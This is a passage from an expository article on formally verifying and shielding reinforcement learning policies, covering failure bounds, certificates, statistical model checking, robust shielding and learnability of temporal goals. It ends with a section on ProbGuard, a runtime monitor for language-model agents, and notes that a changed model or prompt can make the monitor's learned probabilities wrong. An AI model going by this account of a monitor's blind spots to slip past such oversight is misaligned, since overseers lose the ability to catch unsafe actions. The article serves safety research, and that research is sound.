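They tested the method on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. In the first, the agent hits a ball to keep it bouncing. In the second, it controls a car that must not hit the car ahead, and in the third it balances a pole. The table shows some of the results. Merging means reusing an earlier region when a new one lies entirely inside it, which saves time but can loosen the bound.

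| Task | Steps | Regions | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, few starting states | 20 | Rectangles, merged | 0% | 1 |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | Rectangles, merged | 63% | 30 |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | Octagons, merged | 0% | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Coarse rectangles, merged | 62% | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Finer octagons, not merged | 3.1% | 152 |
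| Pole | 6 | Coarse rectangles, not merged | 5.7% | 69 |

For cruise control, a finer calculation alone reduced the bound from 62% to 3.1%. An engineer who stopped after the first result might have rejected an acceptable controller.

The number of steps is a more serious limit. Bacci and Parker allowed three hours per run, and the horizons in the table are typically the longest they could check in that time. In the cruise control task, the car may start 3 metres behind the one ahead, driving 4 metres per second faster, and it can brake by only 1 metre per second each second. It needs 8 metres to match the other car's speed, so even at full braking it collides after about 0.84 seconds. The bound of 3.1% from every starting state holds only because the seven steps end before that collision.

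### Certificates that decrease on average

A supermartingale certificate avoids the time limit and does not follow the system from region to region. It is a function $V$ that gives every state a number of zero or more, and it has to meet three conditions:

- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state, for some number $\beta$ above 1.
- From any state outside the goal where $V$ is below $\beta$, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is lower by at least some fixed amount.

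The average of $V$ over many runs therefore never rises above 1. If more than a fraction $1/\beta$ of runs reached an unsafe state, those runs alone would push the average above 1, so the probability of failure is at most $1/\beta$. The remaining runs must reach the goal, because $V$ cannot keep falling on average without going below zero.

In the earlier road-crossing example, the robot has a 90% chance at each step of still waiting and a 0.5% chance of a fall. Let $V$ be 1 while it waits, 0 after a delivery and 19 after a fall. From the waiting state, the expected next value of $V$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.005 × 19 = 0.995, which is less than the current value of 1. The probability of a fall is therefore at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. The true probability is 5%.

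For a neural network policy in a continuous environment, $V$ is hard to find by hand. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the standard approach, which trains a second neural network to serve as $V$. A verifier searches for states that break one of the conditions, training continues on those states, and the process repeats until the verifier proves that no such states remain. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a certificate with the same $1/\beta$ bound for continuous-time systems, and also looks at training the policy and the certificate together.

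The proof still requires a model of the environment, because the third condition depends on where each action leads. The verifier must also check the conditions at infinitely many points, which is another neural network verification problem. If training never produces a valid certificate, the policy may be unsafe, or a certificate may exist that the search didn't find.

### Sampling runs of a fixed policy

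Statistical model checking estimates probabilities from simulated runs, so it gives a confidence level instead of a proof. But it works with continuous states and networks of any size, and it does not have to store the states it visits.

By the two-sided Hoeffding inequality, 18,445 runs are enough to keep the error within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and about 1.8 million are enough to keep it within a tenth of a percentage point. These numbers don't depend on how many states the model has, even if it has infinitely many.

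Many programs calculate the confidence interval incorrectly, according to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024). A common mistake is to use the textbook Wald interval, which assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the long route, with a 0.1% chance of a fall each time, and makes 50 test deliveries. It has a 95% chance of completing all of them without a fall, in which case the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%. A 95% confidence interval calculated this way therefore misses the true risk at least 95% of the time. With no falls in 50 deliveries, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 7.1%.

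They also warn against adding runs until the interval is narrow enough. Doing so is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the results then influence when the test stops.

Exact calculation is better suited to rare events than simulation. COOL-MC took under a minute to calculate that Gross's bridge policy has a probability of about 1.2 in a million of ever using up its budget. A simulator would need an average of about 855,000 20-year runs to produce one such case.

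### The scale reached by 2026

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish checking a single decision from checking a whole run. Checking a single decision might mean determining whether a robot ever moves forward when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead, for any readings within a given range. This kind of check needs no model of the environment and has the most mature tools. But a policy can pass it in every state and still fail over a long run, because small errors build up.

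Marzari and colleagues describe scalability as the main bottleneck in verifying a policy over whole runs, and note that the field has no standard benchmarks. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri and Soudjani, 2026) builds interval MDPs from data and tests the method on systems including a planar robot model with four state variables. This model is far simpler than the simulated walking robots used to test TRPO and CPO.

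Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because their actions depend on an internal state as well as on the current observation. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that existing methods cannot effectively verify recurrent networks, which carry such a state from step to step. Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as another open problem. A transformer's calculations do not split into linear pieces as a ReLU network's do.

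One way around these limits is to replace the network with something simpler. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts a small finite-memory controller from a trained network and verifies the controller, but only tests the network itself, usually on more than 2,000 episodes. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) trains a simplified copy of the policy that works on a finite set of states. In both cases the guarantee applies to the replacement, so engineers who want to rely on it have to deploy the replacement.

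### When the policy's observations are wrong

A proof assumes that the network sees the true state unless the engineers model sensor errors. Gross's bridge model assumes exact condition ratings, although he notes that real inspectors can differ by several points on the same component.

If the error in the observations is known and fixed, a model checker can apply it to every observation before querying the network. Gross replaced the exact rating of one bridge with three broad categories, and the failure probability stayed at about 3.5%. He then replaced the year in every observation with one of the last four in the plan, and the probability rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the policy schedules too little maintenance near the end of the plan, when later failures no longer affect its reward.

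An unknown error requires a worst-case calculation. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, collect every action that the network might take in state $s$ if one of its inputs is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\Omega(s) = \{\pi(s') : s' \text{ differs from } s \text{ by at most } \varepsilon \text{ in that input}\}.$$

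When this set contains several actions, the model checker tries them all and reports the highest probability of failure. Suppose the delivery robot rates ice from 0 to 10 and takes the short route only at readings of 3 or less. If its sensor can be wrong by one point, the robot may take either route when the true level is 3 or 4. The calculation then includes short trips at level 4, which the policy was supposed to avoid.

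The result covers every pattern of errors up to $\varepsilon$, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the robot's state at each step. It therefore overstates the risk from ordinary random noise, and it gives no guarantee if the sensor is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. For continuous states, engineers could get a similar guarantee by enlarging each region by the largest sensor error before bounding the network's action probabilities. This would widen the ranges of those probabilities and loosen the bound on failure.

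## What remains of the proof when the model is wrong or learned?

A model checker takes every transition probability as given, so an error in one of them carries over into the result. Assuming a 5% risk of a fall on the short route, the delivery robot can take that route 2.3% of the time and still meet a 10% limit on the probability of a fall within 50 deliveries. If the real risk is 8%, that probability rises to 13%. The checker cannot detect the error because it has no data about the real route.

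A small error can matter more if it affects a common action. Suppose the 5% is right but the long route's risk is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The probability of a fall within 50 deliveries is then 14.3%, since the robot takes the long route on nearly 98% of them.

If the model's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most $\eta$ in total variation at every step, the computed probability of failure within $H$ steps is wrong by at most $H\eta$. In the first example, the model's fall rate for the robot is 0.068 percentage points too low per delivery, so the error over 50 deliveries can't exceed 3.4 points, and the actual error is 3.0. Longer horizons therefore need more accurate models, and with no time limit the bound gives no information.

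### Intervals estimated from data

Engineers can estimate the transition probabilities from data and put a confidence interval around each one. Suppose they record 50 falls in 1,000 trips on the short route and 20 falls in 20,000 trips on the long route. The observed rates match the model's 5% and 0.1%. The Clopper–Pearson upper bounds, at 97.5% confidence each, are 6.5% and 0.154%, and both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

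The result is an interval MDP, like those that bound the behaviour of a neural network, except that here the ranges come from limited data. Let $I(s,a)$ be the set of next-state distributions that fit the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$. The worst-case probability of failure within $k$ steps is 1 in a failure state. In any other state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\max_{P \in I(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, x_{k-1}(s').$$

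To find the maximum, the checker gives every next state the lowest probability its interval allows, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

If every interval contains the true probability, the true model is among the candidates, and the worst case is at least as bad as the truth. With intervals that all hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, it follows that

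$$\Pr\left(\text{true risk within } H \text{ steps} \le x_H\right) \ge 1-\delta .$$

For the robot that takes the short route 2.3% of the time, the worst-case risk of a fall within 50 deliveries is 13.9%, so the checker no longer certifies the 10% limit. The robot has to cut its short trips to about 0.9% of deliveries. Its certificate then includes both the 10% risk of a fall and 95% confidence that the data were not misleading.

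The intervals describe the model, so they cover every policy at once. Engineers can compare thousands of policies on the same data without dividing $\delta$ among them, which they would have to do if they tested each policy directly. But the intervals account only for random variation in the data, so if the engineers recorded all their trips in summer, the certificate does not cover icy conditions.

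### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a system fails with probability $q$ on each trial, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $q$ or more at 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
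|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

About 3,000 failure-free trials therefore show that a failure rate is below 0.1%. A system needs to be much safer than this to have a good chance of passing. The robot's long route, with a risk of exactly 0.1%, would produce three falls on average in such a test. A route with a risk of 0.01% would pass about 74% of the time.

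Learning a model does not always reduce the number of trials. To show that the long route meets the 10% limit over 50 deliveries, engineers need about 1,420 single deliveries or 29 complete runs of 50 (1,450 deliveries), all without a fall. A model helps more when a failure requires several events in a row, because each event is more common than the failure and engineers can estimate it separately.

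### Robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine intervals with the shield that gives an agent a risk budget for the whole run. The original shield requires the average budget not to grow under the known transition probabilities. The robust version requires this under the worst probabilities in the intervals:

$$\sum_a \pi(a) \max_{P \in I(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, q'(s') \le q .$$

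Each new budget $q'(s')$ must also cover the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from $s'$ in the worst case.

With exact probabilities, this kind of shield let the robot take the short route on its first delivery. With the intervals above, that trip may use 6.5 percentage points of the 10% budget, which leaves 3.7% if the robot doesn't fall. The remaining 49 deliveries need up to 7.3%, even on the long route. The shield therefore blocks the robot from choosing the short route with certainty, but still lets it choose that route with a probability of up to about 43%.

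Their main safety theorem guarantees that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield meets the limit in the real MDP. The data are collected before the agent trains, so the guarantee covers every episode, including the first. Another theorem bounds how much return the agent can lose by obeying the shield, compared with the best safe policy. This loss shrinks as the intervals narrow, but the general bound can contain a constant that grows exponentially with the number of states, so it may be too loose to be informative for any particular dataset.

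No number of samples can completely rule out an event that never occurs in the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineers know which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. Suppose $p_{\min}$ is 1% and an action has led to the same state every time. After 368 samples, the lower bound on that state's probability exceeds 99% at 95% confidence. Any other outcome would then have a probability below 1%, which the assumption rules out. In an MDP with 400 states and four actions, the 5% chance of error must be shared among up to 640,000 transitions, but the number of samples needed per action rises only to about 1,700.

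The experiments covered media streaming, a colour-bomb grid and Pac-Man, with two versions of each and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. A shield based on point estimates without intervals often broke the safety limit when there were few samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit, and their rewards approached those of a shield with the true model as the number of samples increased. In one version of Pac-Man, the robust shields could not be built when there was too little data, because no policy was safe in the worst case.

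The theorem is stronger evidence of safety here than the measurements, because each evaluation used 15 episodes. Even with no violations in 15 episodes, the true violation rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

### Shields that adapt during training

Brorholt and colleagues collect the data during training instead of assuming they exist beforehand. Their agent starts with a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. It counts the transitions it observes as it learns, and after every 1,000 episodes the algorithm re-estimates the model and computes a new shield.

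The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows actions within one percentage point of the safest. If, for example, an action's risk is known only to lie between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

The paper compares three ways of estimating the model: single estimates, confidence intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, and an initial guessed interval that is updated with each batch of data. All three converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data. Only the confidence intervals have a guarantee for finite data, but they sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. The default version uses the updated intervals.

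Even correct intervals would not make all of training safe. The shield does not account for risk the agent has already taken, so small risks can add up. The agent also chooses 5% of its actions at random from the full list, including actions the shield would block, for an average of five random actions in a 100-step episode.

In most of the five test environments, the agent had about as many unsafe episodes during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities. The final policies varied more. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and using it repeatedly narrowed its intervals. Less familiar routes then looked more dangerous, even if they were safer.

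The number of steps the shield looked ahead also had a large effect. In the gravity task, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in:

| Steps ahead | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

Without a shield, the agent crashed in 99.2% of episodes. In another task, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carried a risk at every step. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let it take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. Shields that looked at least 100 steps ahead kept it on the safe road.

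### RECREG with and without a learned model

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy to maximise reward alongside a backup policy trained only to avoid danger. Its shield lets the first policy act if the backup could take over at the next step and keep the risk of ever violating the safety property below an allowance $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup acts. As in Goodall's earlier shield, the probability of a violation is then at most the sum of the allowances, provided the backup is safe enough from every starting state.

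The property may depend on what happened earlier. In a submarine game, for example, the agent is allowed to surface only when it carries a rescued diver. RECREG tracks such rules with a small automaton, whose current state becomes part of the agent's state.

The exact mode of RECREG uses known transition probabilities. The model-based mode estimates them from visit counts and checks each action against the estimate. The theorem for this mode requires the agent to visit every state–action pair a number of times proportional to

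$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is a horizon within which any excessive risk becomes apparent and $\epsilon'$, which can't exceed the step's allowance, is the accuracy of the risk estimate. If the robot divides its 10% equally over 50 deliveries, $\epsilon'$ is at most 0.002. The squared factor alone is then 625 million. Until the agent has made that many visits, the theorem promises nothing, so it does not protect the period in which the model is poor.

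The model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly, without using transition probabilities. Its theorem guarantees that the estimates converge and that the resulting policy meets the limit, but does not bound the number of episodes this takes.

In small test environments, both learning modes almost always reached the required safety probability, failing mainly when there were many states. These figures cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they exclude any earlier violations.

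With known probabilities, RECREG earned more reward than the budget-based shield in all four environments tested, because its agent doesn't have to learn how to divide a budget. On media streaming its measured safety was 95.1%, against a requirement of 96%. The paper reports a standard error or spread of 0.9 percentage points, so this shortfall is compatible with the theorem.

### Why unbounded goals resist learning

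All of these guarantees become harder when a property has no time limit. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs with operators such as "eventually" and "always". It proves that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability, after a finite number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities, only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run meets the goal. This condition holds for "reach the goal within 50 steps" but not for "eventually reach the goal" or "never fall".

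The argument uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. Suppose the robot stands at a gate with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the gate with probability $p$, and each press of the other locks it forever with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot eventually gets through with probability 1 if it always presses the right button, and never does if it always presses the wrong one.

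After $N$ presses, the probability that any press has had an effect is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a billion, a million presses produce an effect only about 0.1% of the time, and otherwise the robot has to guess. More presses do not solve the problem, because for every $N$ there is a $p$ so small that $N$ presses will probably have no effect.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 50 presses, even the right button has about a one in 20 million chance of opening the gate, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. If $p$ is large enough to matter within 50 presses, a moderate number of samples will detect it. Discounting has a similar effect because events far in the future hardly change the return.

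An assumption about the environment can also restore the guarantee. If $p$ is at least 0.1%, about 3,000 presses are enough to see an effect with 95% probability. The minimum probability in robust shielding and the finite horizon in RECREG both rule out dangers that stay hidden for arbitrarily long.

Other researchers replace the goal with one that is easier to learn. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls many of these substitutes "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives and explains that the best policy for the substitute becomes the best for the original goal only as some setting approaches a limit it can never reach.

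### Checking a threshold by sampling

Deciding whether a probability lies above or below a threshold can be easier than finding a nearly optimal policy. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that samples transitions and keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on the highest probability that any policy can achieve. The method samples the actions with the highest upper bounds most often, and stops when both bounds for the starting state lie on the same side of the threshold.

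For properties with a deadline, the algorithm provably stops with probability 1 and gives the right answer with a chosen confidence. Without a deadline, it checks the property and its negation at the same time and extends the horizon of both checks until one succeeds. Both versions require knowing which transitions are possible.

They also assume that the true probability does not equal the threshold. The robot that takes the short route 2.3% of the time has a risk of exactly 10%, so no amount of sampling would reliably show whether it meets a 10% limit. A designer who wants to confirm safety from data needs a policy whose risk is below the limit.

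The algorithm is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues because it sets no limit in advance on the number of samples. It eventually stops, but may take arbitrarily long when the probability is close to the threshold.

All the test runs gave correct answers. On a random MDP with 40 states and a ten-step deadline, the algorithm took about 27 seconds to show that some policy exceeded a threshold and 35 minutes to show that no policy exceeded a higher one. It needs only one bad policy to disprove that every policy is safe, but has to rule out all the alternatives to prove it.

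### Learning what is safe without getting hurt

The data used to compute the robot's intervals include 70 falls. The certified robot, which takes the short route on 0.9% of deliveries, would need about 49,000 deliveries to fall 70 times. Collecting such data with a real robot causes the harm that the certificate is supposed to limit.

A cautious shield could prevent those falls, but it would also block the trips that provide the data. An action that has never been tried has a wide interval, so it looks dangerous and stays untried. Brorholt and colleagues found that when random exploration had to obey the shield, their agent tended to stop exploring once it had found one permitted route. In two environments, this kept it from finding better routes. They therefore let some random actions bypass the shield, accepting extra risk in return for data.

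The other methods rely on knowledge from elsewhere:

| Method | What it assumes in advance | Where its data come from | When its guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | The possible transitions, or their minimum probability | A simulator or past records | From the first training episode |
| Adaptive shielding | The possible transitions | The agent's own episodes | Not for finite data in the default version |
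| RECREG, model-based | Starting states from which the backup is safe, and a finite horizon for danger | The agent's own episodes | After enough visits to every state and action |
| RECREG, model-free | The same | The agent's own episodes | Once learning has converged |
| Goodall's shield for continuous states | A backup controller, a region it never leaves, and smooth dynamics | Episodes under the shield | Once the learned model is accurate |

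Robust shielding can collect data in a simulator without hurting anyone. But the intervals then describe the simulator, so the certificate applies to the real robot only if the simulator's probabilities match the real ones.

Goodall avoids this problem by letting the agent explore outwards from its backup controller's safe region while it learns the dynamics. However, someone must first prove that the controller never leaves that region despite disturbances, which requires a reliable description of how the system behaves there.

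### Learned models of language-model agents

Some researchers now apply probabilistic model checking to agents built on language models. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes states that record an agent's task, memory and tool calls, with labels for facts such as whether the agent has exceeded its budget. One of its examples, ProbGuard, learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's behaviour.

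*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) starts with yes-or-no facts that experts consider relevant to safety. For a household agent, these include whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the program estimates transition probabilities by counting recorded transitions. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 transitions from the same state, or 16.8%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of roughly 12% to 23%.

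While the agent works, ProbGuard uses a PCTL query to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In driving simulations, with a threshold that raised no false alarms, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds in advance.

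The paper analyses how much data the learned chain needs under standard assumptions, but more data cannot correct a poor choice of states. A language model's next action may depend on an instruction from much earlier in the conversation, so two situations that share a state in the chain may carry very different risks. The chain also describes the agent that produced the records. A new version of the language model, or even a prompt from ProbGuard itself, can change the agent's behaviour and make the estimated probabilities wrong.
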